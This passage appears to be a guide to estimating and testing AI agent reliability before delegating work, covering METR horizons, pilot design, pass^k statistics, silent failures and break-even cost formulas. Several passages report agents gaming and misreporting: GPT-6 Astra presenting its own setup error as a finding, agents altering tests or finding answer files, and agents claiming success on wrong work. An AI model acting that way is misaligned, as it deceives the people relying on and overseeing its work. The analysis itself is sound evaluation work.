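The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was only a little over an hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. Under a constant hazard, it would have been nearly four hours. A deployer who needs the agent to succeed four times out of five would therefore greatly overestimate the length of task it can handle by relying on the 50% horizon. Even an 80% success rate is a low standard for a task such as paying suppliers.

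Opus 4.6 is now well behind the best agents. The warning about measurements above 16 hours dates from May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, adds much longer tasks and reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow tenfold in a year, so a figure for last year's model is little help in judging this year's. The rate applies to the best agents on METR's kind of task, so a company can't assume its own success rate will improve as fast.

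### Tasks that need judgment

The November update also includes tasks that a program cannot score. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But models are improving. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while a year earlier it rated models "clearly below the bar".

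A likely reason for the difference is how companies train these models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding, which is easy when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but much harder when success is vague or takes months to show. In the invoice job, a program can check that the columns add up, but deciding whether a missing $40 is a mistake or an agreed discount requires knowledge of the supplier.

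Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested agents on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It graded the results by the standards its staff apply to colleagues. In October, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

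That is far from succeeding 65% of the time. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work with such a score. If a task had ten independent requirements and an agent had a 65% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten about once in 75 attempts. A score for partial success resembles the reliability of a single step, so a deployer who reads it as the success rate for the whole task will be far too optimistic.

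In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, and someone who read only the write-up might have believed it. Agents did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at picking up a style from examples. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered one, while Epoch's designer had made a simple chart.

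Epoch had also removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that work. Dropping tasks that agents have mastered makes a test's average understate how much of the job they can do. Still, newer models fall short on the remaining tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI ability, and none met the standard for an employee.

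### Work that people actually delegated

The evidence closest to a deployer's situation comes from OpenAI, which has published figures on the tasks its researchers give to agents. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, followed in November.

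The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The 46% includes only tasks that the agents finished without anyone stepping in. This is compatible with the first report, since an agent can complete some tasks that take days and still fail at more than half of those that take a few hours.

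Success depended heavily on the kind of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but at only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, or running a finished model. If both kinds of task took three hours and the hazard were constant, the agents' half-life would be nearly nine hours for the checks and an hour and a half for the coding. A company that knew only the average success rate of 46% would badly misjudge the agents' chances at either kind of task.

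These figures are less exact than METR's in some ways. METR can time several people on the same task, but an employer rarely pays someone to redo work that an agent has finished, so the length of a delegated task is usually an estimate. Finishing without intervention is also an imperfect measure of success. A researcher may accept a result that contains an error, which would count as a success, or change the plan when the agent was doing well, which would count as a failure.

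People also choose what to delegate, and their choices change as agents improve. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 40% to 70% on routine tasks and from 10% to 30% on hard ones. If routine tasks fall from 80% to 40% of what people delegate, the overall rate rises by only 12 points, from 34% to 46%, which is less than the gain on either kind of task. If people instead learn which tasks an agent fails at and stop delegating them, the overall rate will rise even though the agent is no better.

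A company new to agents lacks that experience and may hand over tasks that OpenAI's researchers would have known to keep. It also lacks their skill at writing instructions for an agent. For both reasons, 46% may be too high an estimate for its own four-hour tasks.

### How large the gap is between tests and real work

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap between horizons on tests and in real work is enormous. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons in real work at OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's chart, at an 80% success rate. The figures for Google draw on its model card for Gemini 4 Argon. For the test horizons, Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR horizons.

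For the best model available on 1 September 2026, this extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon in Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compares each company's work with the extrapolated horizon of the matching model, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. His explanation is that benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of the mess of real work.

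One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for the comparison, and a rough calculation supports that objection. In February, Opus 4.6 had a measured 80% horizon of a little over an hour. METR says that its 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, so we can apply the doubling time of 3.6 months to both. The best agent would then have reached about four hours by September. That is 20 times OpenAI's internal figure, compared with 133 times in Naam's extrapolation. The size of the gap depends on the extrapolation, but a factor of 20 would still matter a great deal to a deployer.

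Anthropic might also be so far ahead that data from OpenAI and Google understate what the best agents can do. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published comparable figures, so nobody outside the company can check this directly. Such a lead would not explain the whole gap, because the ratios of 33 and 41 already allow for differences between models.

The objection about impossible tasks seems the most important for someone deciding what to delegate. A person has completed most of METR's tasks, so we know those can be done. At work, people sometimes ask for things that can't be done, or leave out a file the agent needs. If one task in five were impossible, even a perfect agent would complete only 80% of them, and its success rate could fall below 80% by chance at any task length.

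OpenAI's figures suggest that agents may fail some tasks whatever their length. If agents complete 46% of three-hour tasks and the hazard is constant, they should complete 95% of 12-minute tasks, but Naam's figure implies that they complete only 80%. Suppose that 15% of tasks are impossible for agents at any length. Agents would then complete 54% of the remaining three-hour tasks and 94% of the remaining 12-minute ones, which is close to what a constant hazard predicts. Their 80% horizon on those remaining tasks would be about an hour, five times the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. The 15% is an assumption, and the two figures may describe slightly different months, but even a modest share of impossible tasks can make the measured 80% horizon much shorter.

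The deployer still has to deal with those tasks. If a delivery note is missing from the invoice job, neither the agent nor a bookkeeper can complete it correctly from the files alone, but the bookkeeper would phone the supplier. Before concluding that an agent is unreliable, it is worth checking whether a person with only the same files would have succeeded.

### How much the numbers move

METR's own revisions have been fairly small. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. Those intervals were wide, though, and they do not cover every source of error.

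METR's analysis treats the time each task takes a person as known exactly, although it may come from a few people or from an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty, which widened the intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If METR's times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a twelve-hour horizon could really be five hours or 28. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's chart is better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of how long a task any one of them can do.

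Nguyen and Fithian reached a related conclusion by a different method. They fitted a curve that allows for the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, and they also calculated a general ability score for each AI without using human completion times to place it on the scale. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons. On their account, METR may be measuring general ability at its software tasks and expressing it in hours. If so, the horizons would still rank agents correctly, even if the hours were not quite right.

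Their improved curve greatly changes the estimated horizons of older models in the 2 to 15 minute range, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals, but it changes little for the strongest models.

The link between length and difficulty may also be weaker outside software. Nguyen and Fithian mention that METR found little relation between how long a task takes a person and how often AI succeeds at it when the task involves understanding videos, and that another group found the same across a broad range of jobs. If that holds for bookkeeping, we could not predict much about whether an agent can do the invoice job from the four hours it takes a person.

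Cheating can also distort a horizon, as when an agent finds the expected answer in a file or alters the test so that anything passes. It distorted METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Suppose an agent attempts a four-hour task six times, with three honest successes, two runs in which it cheats and one ordinary failure. Its success rate is 83% if the cheating runs count as successes, 75% if METR leaves them out, and 50% if they count as failures. On a log-logistic curve with β = 1, these rates would imply 50% horizons of 20, 12 and 4 hours. None is obviously correct, because an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to do the work honestly. A deployer will usually want the lowest figure, because work that only appears correct is no use to them.

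### A first guess for your own task

Suppose that the invoice company is considering an agent with a published 50% horizon of more than 16 hours. METR's warning about measurements in that range is a good reason to treat it as 16. The agent's slope also matters, and β = 0.6 roughly matches the relation between the 50% and 80% horizons of Opus 4.6. The log-logistic formula gives

S = 1 / (1 + (4/16)^0.6) = 70%

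for a four-hour job. The company can then adjust this figure for the ways in which its job and METR's tasks differ:

| Assumption | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| 16-hour horizon, four-hour job | 70% |
| The job would take a newcomer eight hours | 60% |
| The true horizon is also shorter by a factor of 2.3, or about 7 hours | 48% |

The last figure is close to the 46% that OpenAI reported for delegated tasks of two to four hours. The agreement is partly luck, because different adjustments would have given a different answer. Still, two rough methods using different data both give a starting estimate of a little under half. A company that saw 16 hours in a headline would probably expect much better.

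The company should then adjust its guess for the kind of work. OpenAI's data ranges from 25% for complex inference coding to 79% for checks on training runs, which suggests how large the adjustment could be. An invoice job belongs towards the upper end if every document is present and a written rule covers every discrepancy. If the bookkeeper relies on emails, habits and phone calls, the company should start towards the lower end, or write down what the bookkeeper knows before trying an agent. The company's harness may also be worse than METR's, which METR chooses and adjusts before measuring.

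With a guess of 48%, the agent is more likely to get the invoices consistently right or consistently wrong than to get them right every other month. In METR's data, 83% of the combinations of agent and task had the same outcome on every run. Nguyen and Fithian would expect about 60% if the runs were independent and the ordinary curve gave the right probabilities. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about whether this agent can do this job, which pilot runs can test.

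## Measuring an agent's reliability on your own tasks

The invoice company can test an agent on months that its bookkeeper has already reconciled. It gives the agent copies of the files as they stood before the bookkeeper started, then compares the agent's balances with those in the books. The agent has no access to the bank or the live accounts, so its mistakes do no harm.

### Setting up the pilot

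Before the first run, the company should write down what counts as success. For the invoice job, this could mean that every supplier's balance is right to the cent, every correction has a stated reason, and no other record has changed. If the company sets the standard after seeing the results, it will be tempted to accept a balance that is off by $40.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) sets a standard of this kind for customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has tools and a set of company rules. The score depends on whether the database ends up in the right state, so an agent that tells the customer a refund has gone through gets no credit unless the refund is in the database.

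The tasks should come from real work, chosen at random so that nobody leaves out the difficult months. They should also vary in length. The company could test the agent on single suppliers, which take the bookkeeper about 12 minutes each, then on groups of five, then on whole months. If the company rewrites the agent's instructions after seeing failures, it needs to measure the improvement on months it hasn't tested yet, because the new instructions may fix only the problems it has already seen.

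Each task needs several runs, each with a clean copy of the files. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a number called the temperature sets how much, but setting it to zero doesn't make an agent repeatable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set it to zero wherever a model allowed it and still got different outcomes from identical runs. They attributed the variation to causes such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic and server load.

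Someone who didn't run the agent should judge the results, preferably without knowing which are the agent's. Mixing in some of the bookkeeper's own reconciliations makes blind judging possible and also shows how often the bookkeeper is wrong. The reference answers may contain mistakes too. In τ-bench, 24 of the 50 airline tasks had faults such as a wrong answer key or an ambiguous instruction, and agents scored significantly higher when Rabanser and colleagues excluded those tasks. When the agent's result differs from the books, the judge should check the invoices.

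The judge should also note the step at which the first error occurred, because that error may have caused the later ones. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tracked how often agents failed before finishing the first part of a task. For one model, GLM-4.5 Air, this rose from 1% of runs on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. An early first error suggests that clearer instructions could help, while a late one suggests that the agent is losing track of its work.

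### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers summarise repeated runs in two ways with confusingly similar names. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k succeed. If every run of a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Two agents with the same average score can differ greatly on both:

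| Agent | Single run | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time on every task | 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |
| Always right on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

An agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to work with. Once the company knows which tasks those are (invoices from suppliers who bill in a foreign currency, say), it can leave them to the bookkeeper and delegate the rest with light checking. Running the agent again on a task it has failed would waste money.

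If the agent instead fails one run in ten on everything, the company can't tell in advance which results will be wrong, so someone has to check them all. A second attempt will usually succeed, but this only helps if the reviewer can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Otherwise the company has different reconciliations and no way to choose between them. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, yet unacceptable running unattended. For a monthly job, pass^12 is the chance of a year without a failure, which is 28% if each run has a 90% chance of success.

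To estimate pass^k from a pilot, take each task separately. If c of its n runs succeeded, work out the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure:

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four successes in five runs, both runs succeeded in 6 of the 10 possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. The company then averages these estimates over all its tasks.

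When some tasks are easier than others, raising the average success rate to the power k underestimates how often an agent will pass k runs in a row. GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single run, according to Khanal and colleagues. If it had a 61% chance on each task, it would have passed eight runs in a row only 2% of the time. The actual figure was about 25%, so it must have completed some tasks almost every time.

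### Whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files. They ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail 20% of the time.

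The agents' accuracy rose a great deal over those 24 months, but their overall reliability score improved only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely noticeable one on GAIA. Most agents coped well when a tool broke, but many did worse when the same request was reworded, so a company should word its pilot instructions the way its staff will. The most common rule violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which is a bad sign for an invoice job.

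The Princeton reliability score deliberately leaves out accuracy. Its consistency measure for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that improves from 10% to 90% on every task therefore has a consistency of 0.64 before and after, although its pass^8 rises from practically zero to 43%. So reliability by this measure has lagged behind accuracy, but a deployer who wants the job done right every time has gained more than the score reflects.

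Even on very easy questions, newer models still succeed less often when they must be right repeatedly than on a single try. In November, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions about text and pictures, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of one question and three close variants. To pass a family, a model must answer each of the four questions correctly four times, for a total of 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, but they passed only 85.8% of families on average.

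If errors fell at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The leading models did much better because their errors were concentrated in certain families. Misreading a picture accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. A company whose suppliers send scanned or photographed invoices should therefore measure the agent's accuracy on those separately from its accuracy on text invoices.

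The exam doesn't measure how often models fail ordinary questions, because Google kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal. The models answered single questions without tools, so the results can't replace a test of an agent.

*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google keeps 432 of the 544 questions private so that models can't learn the answers in training. The invoice company similarly needs to keep the bookkeeper's finished reconciliations out of any folder the agent can open.

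### How many runs to make

Suppose that an agent completes N runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − f)^N. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of f that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − f)^N = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − f) is close to −f when f is small, so

f ≈ 3/N

Thirty clean runs therefore leave room for a failure rate of about 10%, and showing 99% reliability takes about 300 clean runs. Any failure raises the number:

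| Failures seen | Runs needed to show 90% | To show 95% | To show 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The company should fix the number of runs in advance. If it keeps extending the pilot until the result looks good, the 95% no longer holds.

Rejecting a poor agent takes far fewer runs. An agent with a true success rate of 95% would fail two or more of its first five runs only about 2% of the time, so two failures in five runs are a strong reason to doubt that rate. A middling result is harder to interpret. If the agent succeeds in 14 of 20 separate months, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 48% to 85%.

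These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same month are not. Suppose that the company has three years of records and runs each of the 36 months nine times, for 324 runs. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs on the same month, T months with K runs each are worth about

T × K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

independent runs. That is 324 if ρ is 0, 65 if it is 0.5, and only 36 if the agent always gets the same result on the same month. METR's agents usually did have the same outcome on every run of a task, so extra months are worth more than extra repeats.

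Three runs of each task are enough for a first look at whether an agent fails at random or always on the same tasks. Over 20 tasks, an agent that fails 10% of the time at random would have mixed results on about five of them, while an agent that always fails the same tasks would have none.

Checking the results can cost more than running the agent. Khanal and colleagues paid $4.26 for 1,322 runs of inexpensive models. If the bookkeeper, at $50 an hour, spent an hour checking each of 299 reconciliations, the bill would be about $15,000. It is much cheaper for a program to compare the balances with the books and for a person to check only the differences and a sample of the matches.

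### Measuring single steps

Testing individual steps can cost less than testing whole jobs, but only if the company can run the steps separately. Matching an invoice to its order suits this kind of test because the company has thousands of old invoices with known matches, and a program can check the results. If the agent makes 3,000 matches without an error, its error rate on that step is probably below 0.1%. Testing steps separately is especially useful when one kind of step causes most of the failures.

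Counting correct steps within whole runs doesn't by itself improve the estimate of S. Thirty clean runs of the invoice job contain 3,000 clean steps, which puts r at 0.999 or better. Over 100 steps, that implies an S of at least 90%, which is also what the 3/N rule gives for the 30 whole runs.

Late steps need to be tested separately. If an agent makes its first error at step 12, its work at step 80 doesn't show how well it would have done if the earlier work had been correct. To test step 80, the company can start the agent there with a correct record of the first 79 steps. The record should be as long as it would be in a real run, because a long record can itself make a model less accurate.

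Multiplying the measured rates can still give the wrong answer, because an agent may handle each requirement alone but fail when they all apply at once. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, gives the example of planning a trip that must meet a budget and many other requirements. GPT-4 met single requirements far more often than whole sets of them, and only 0.6% of its finished plans met every one. Later reasoning models reached about 10%, and about 65% when separate programs checked their plans. In the invoice job, an agent might match every credit note to a plausible invoice but use the same note twice.

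Khanal and colleagues argue that success rates fall faster with task length than the product rule predicts. They treat their long tasks as four times the length of their short ones. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so the rule predicts that it would complete 0.758^4, or 33%, of long ones. It completed 22%. But when we apply the same calculation to all ten of their models, eight do better on long tasks than the rule predicts. DeepSeek V3, for example, completed 85%, while the rule predicts 74%. The factor of four is also doubtful, since the short tasks take a person up to five minutes and the long ones take between 30 minutes and two hours. An estimate from separate steps could be too high or too low, so the company should compare it with at least a few whole runs.

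### Testing at the full length

A ranking of agents on short tasks may not hold on long ones. Khanal and colleagues ran ten models with freely available weights on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. In the simpler harness, average success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. Five of the models show how the order changed:

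| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95% | 90% | 79% | 67% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 94% | 94% | 82% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 93% | 85% | 80% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 47% | 22% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 44% | 37% | 55% |

GLM-4.5 Air ranked first of the ten models on the shortest tasks and fourth on the longest. Its lead on the shortest tasks was within the margin of error, so a company choosing by short tests would have been picking almost at random among the top four, with a one-in-four chance of getting a model that scored 13 to 16 points below the other three on long tasks. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B were level on the shortest tasks and 20 points apart on the longest. Both rankings use the average success of single runs, so they show the effect of task length but not of consistency.

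The kind of work also mattered. On a score that gives credit for partly finished tasks, software work fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest tasks, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes often need 4 to 8 actions from an agent, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks of the same length. The invoice job also involves documents, but its 100 dependent steps make it a poor match for those tasks.

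A pilot can end up measuring mostly short tasks by accident. In a trial run, three of the models ran on free accounts and reached their daily limit after the short tasks but before the long ones, which raised their apparent success rates by up to 15%. A company should rerun tasks that stop for reasons like this or count them as failures, since dropping them leaves mostly the easy ones.

### Counting silent failures

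Counting the runs that end with "task complete" measures how often the agent stops and reports success, which it may do when the work is wrong. Suppose that 40 runs of the invoice job, one for each of 40 past months, turn out like this:

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent stopped and reported a problem | 4 |
| Finished and correct | 24 |
| Finished and wrong, and the usual checks caught it | 7 |
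| Finished and wrong, and the usual checks missed it | 5 |

The agent reported success in 36 runs, or 90%, but its end-to-end success rate was 60%. The five errors that the usual checks missed are silent failures. They make up 12.5% of all runs, the figure to use for estimating their cost. They also make up 5 of the 29 results that the company would have accepted, so an accepted reconciliation has a 17% chance of being wrong. The four runs in which the agent reported a problem are not successes, but they are worth recording separately because they cost much less than a wrong payment.

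Silent failures get past the usual checks, so counting them requires a separate one. In a pilot, comparing the agent's results with the bookkeeper's balances can reveal them. Live work has no finished answers to compare against, so someone has to redo a random sample of the accepted results from the original invoices. Auditing only the results that look odd would miss the errors that look normal. The 3/N rule applies here too, so if 30 audits find no errors, up to about one in ten accepted results could still be wrong.

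### When the figures expire

A new version of the model needs new tests, because it may be better on average and still fail a task that the old one always completed. Changes to the harness can also make performance worse, even when they seem likely to help. Khanal and colleagues gave their agents a notepad for recording important facts, and it hurt six of the ten models and clearly helped none.

The company's own files also change, for example when a large supplier adopts a new invoice format. Such changes can make an agent less reliable without anyone noticing, so Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time.

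Rerunning the agent on a fixed set of 20 past months is a practical test after every change, provided the old version passed all 20. If the new version's success rate has dropped to 80%, it has only a 1% chance of passing all 20. At 95%, it will pass them all more than a third of the time, so smaller declines may show up only in the audits of live work.

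## The success rate at which delegating pays

Once the invoice company has estimated S, it has to decide whether S is high enough to delegate the job. On cost alone, delegating makes sense if it costs less on average than the $200 the company pays the bookkeeper to do the job. We assume that the bookkeeper checks the agent's work and redoes the whole job by hand if they find a mistake.

### The expected cost of delegating

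The company pays for the agent (a) and for the check (v) every time. If the result is right, it pays nothing more. If the result is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − S, the check catches it with probability d, and the company pays the full price of doing the job by hand (H). With probability 1 − d the check misses the mistake, and the company bears the loss from a silent failure (L). The expected cost is therefore

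a + v + (1 − S)[dH + (1 − d)L]

Delegating breaks even when this equals H. Solving for S gives the break-even success rate:

S* = 1 − (H − a − v) / (dH + (1 − d)L)

The numerator is what the company saves when the agent succeeds, and the denominator is the average cost of a failure. If a failure costs twice as much as a success saves, the agent has to succeed at least half the time.

Suppose the agent costs $5 per job, and the bookkeeper spends half an hour ($25) on the check and catches 90% of failures. A silent failure costs $2,000, perhaps because the company pays the wrong supplier and can't get all the money back. A success then saves $170, and an average failure costs 0.9 × $200 + 0.1 × $2,000, or $380, so S* is 55%. The agent succeeds only 37% of the time, so delegating doesn't pay. It would cost about $271 per job, made up of $30 for the agent and the check, $114 for redoing the work,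 and $127 for silent failures, which happen in only 6% of jobs.

The formula leaves out the bookkeeper's own mistakes, so it overstates S*. If the bookkeeper makes an undetected $2,000 mistake in one month out of 50, doing the job by hand costs an average of $240 a month, and S* falls to about 50%. The formula also leaves out the cost of setting up the agent, which counts against delegating. With a success rate of 70%, delegating would save $56 a month, so the company would need 18 months to recover $1,000 spent on a pilot and instructions.

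### Why the check matters so much

Changing one or two of the numbers shows which of them matter:

| Change to the invoice job | S* |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| The agent is free | 54% |
| The check takes an hour but catches no more | 62% |
| The check catches only half of failures | 85% |
| A silent failure costs $20,000 | 92% |
| The check takes an hour and catches 99% of failures | 33% |

The agent's price hardly matters here. The agent with a 37% success rate pays for itself only in the last row, at an expected cost of $193. Half an hour of extra checking would make delegating pay, which might otherwise require a much better agent. Extra checking is worthwhile if it costs less than (1 − S) × (L − H) × the increase in d. Here it costs $25 and saves $103. The company has to measure whether another half hour really raises d that much.

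A more skilful agent can cost more to use if more of its failures go unnoticed. In the 40 pilot runs imagined earlier, the agent succeeded 60% of the time, and the company learned of 69% of the failures. At the prices above, delegating to it would cost $335 per job. That is $64 more than delegating to the agent that succeeds 37% of the time but whose mistakes the bookkeeper nearly always catches.

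Checking time is also hard to predict. Karen Feigh, who studies cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, points out that people usually know when something they are making is finished, but not when to stop checking. She explains that a checker doesn't know whether an error exists, where it might be or what it would look like (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*). A bookkeeper who has found nothing after half an hour can't tell whether the reconciliation is correct or still contains a mistake.

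In software companies, checking appears to limit the gains from agents. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After a company adopted agents, its engineers produced 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pieces of work for review. The number of tasks the companies finished didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent more of the code back for revision. In terms of the formula, *a* produced a lot of extra code, but *v* rose.

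### When an average should not decide

An expected cost is an average over many jobs, and a company only gets the average if it survives the bad ones. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100,000 has an expected cost of $100. A large company can treat that like a $100 fee, but the loss would bankrupt a company with $60,000 in the bank. Expected cost is also misleading for losses that later savings can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of the accounts.

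L normally includes only the company's own losses, not harm to other people. If the agent fails to pay a small supplier and the supplier can't pay its staff, most of the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk and get none of the $170. The company should add an estimate of that harm to L, but even a favourable total doesn't entitle it to risk the staff's wages.

When L is very large, the company also can't find out whether its agent is good enough. If a silent failure in the invoice job cost $1 million, S* would be 99.83%. Showing that an agent is that reliable would take nearly 1,800 clean runs by the 3/N rule, or almost 150 years of monthly invoices. In such cases it is better to look for a way to delegate the rest of the work and leave the dangerous action, such as sending the money, to a person.

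### GDPval and the cost of trying a model first

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of trying a model first with the cost of working unaided. Professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks based on their own work, and other professionals then compared unlabelled results from models and people. On the 220 tasks in the cost analysis, a person took an average of 404 minutes to do the work, at a cost of $361, while reviewing a model's result took 109 minutes and cost $86.

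In the simplest scenario, a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected cost is the cost of the model, plus the cost of the review, plus (1 − w) times the cost of doing the task by hand, where w is the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's result. This is the formula above with w in place of S and a detection rate of 1, which means the review catches every bad result. L then drops out and S* is (a + v)/H, or about 24% here.

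| Model | Win rate (w) | One try, then by hand | Retry until satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.18 | 1.63 |

The last two columns give the cost of working unaided divided by the cost with the model, so a figure below 1 means the model makes the work more expensive. GPT-4o is below the break-even rate and the other three are above it. Ignoring the cost of reviewing and redoing work makes GPT-4o, the worst model in the table, look like the best value, at more than 5,000 times cheaper than a person, compared with 474 times for GPT-5.

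GPT-5 is now an old model, and newer ones would presumably win more often. But as long as the review costs $86, even a perfect model would cut the cost of this work by only about three quarters.

The assumption that reviewers catch every failure seems doubtful, since the graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. If reviewers catch only 90% of failures, and a silent failure costs ten times as much as doing the task by hand, as in the invoice job, the break-even success rate rises from 24% to 60%. Delegating to GPT-5 is then no longer worthwhile.

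Producing better work than an experienced professional is a high standard, though. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate GPT-5's losing results, and the experts most often called them acceptable but weaker than the human ones. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If a company accepts any usable result, GPT-5's success rate on these tasks is closer to 82%, and trying it first makes the work 2.4 times cheaper, assuming a perfect check.

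About 3% of the losing results were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. These made up at most 2% of all GPT-5's results, and the paper acknowledges that its cost analysis excludes them. With one try, GPT-5 saved about $55 per task. If reviewers missed one catastrophic result in ten and each miss cost about $30,000, the losses would cancel that saving.

The conditions also favoured the models, because the instructions gave them the full context. GPT-5 did worse when its instructions were less than half as long and it had to work out what was missing. Win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer, so trying the model first could lose money on some long tasks even if it saves money on average across all 220.

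### Whether to try again

When the check catches a failure, the company can run the agent again instead of giving the task to the bookkeeper. If every run is independent, this is the same choice it faced at the start, with the same costs and chance of success, so a retry saves money only if S is above S*. In GDPval's table, retrying likewise makes the three better models even cheaper to use, but it raises the cost of using GPT-4o from slightly above the cost of working by hand to almost twice that cost.

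Retrying until the check passes costs, on average,

[a + v + (1 − S)(1 − d)L] / [1 − (1 − S)d]

Retrying the invoice job until the check passes costs $365, compared with $271 for a single try followed by the bookkeeper. Each new run gives the agent another chance to make a mistake that the check misses, so silent failures rise from 6% of jobs with one try to 15% with retries. If the check caught every mistake, retrying would cost only $82.

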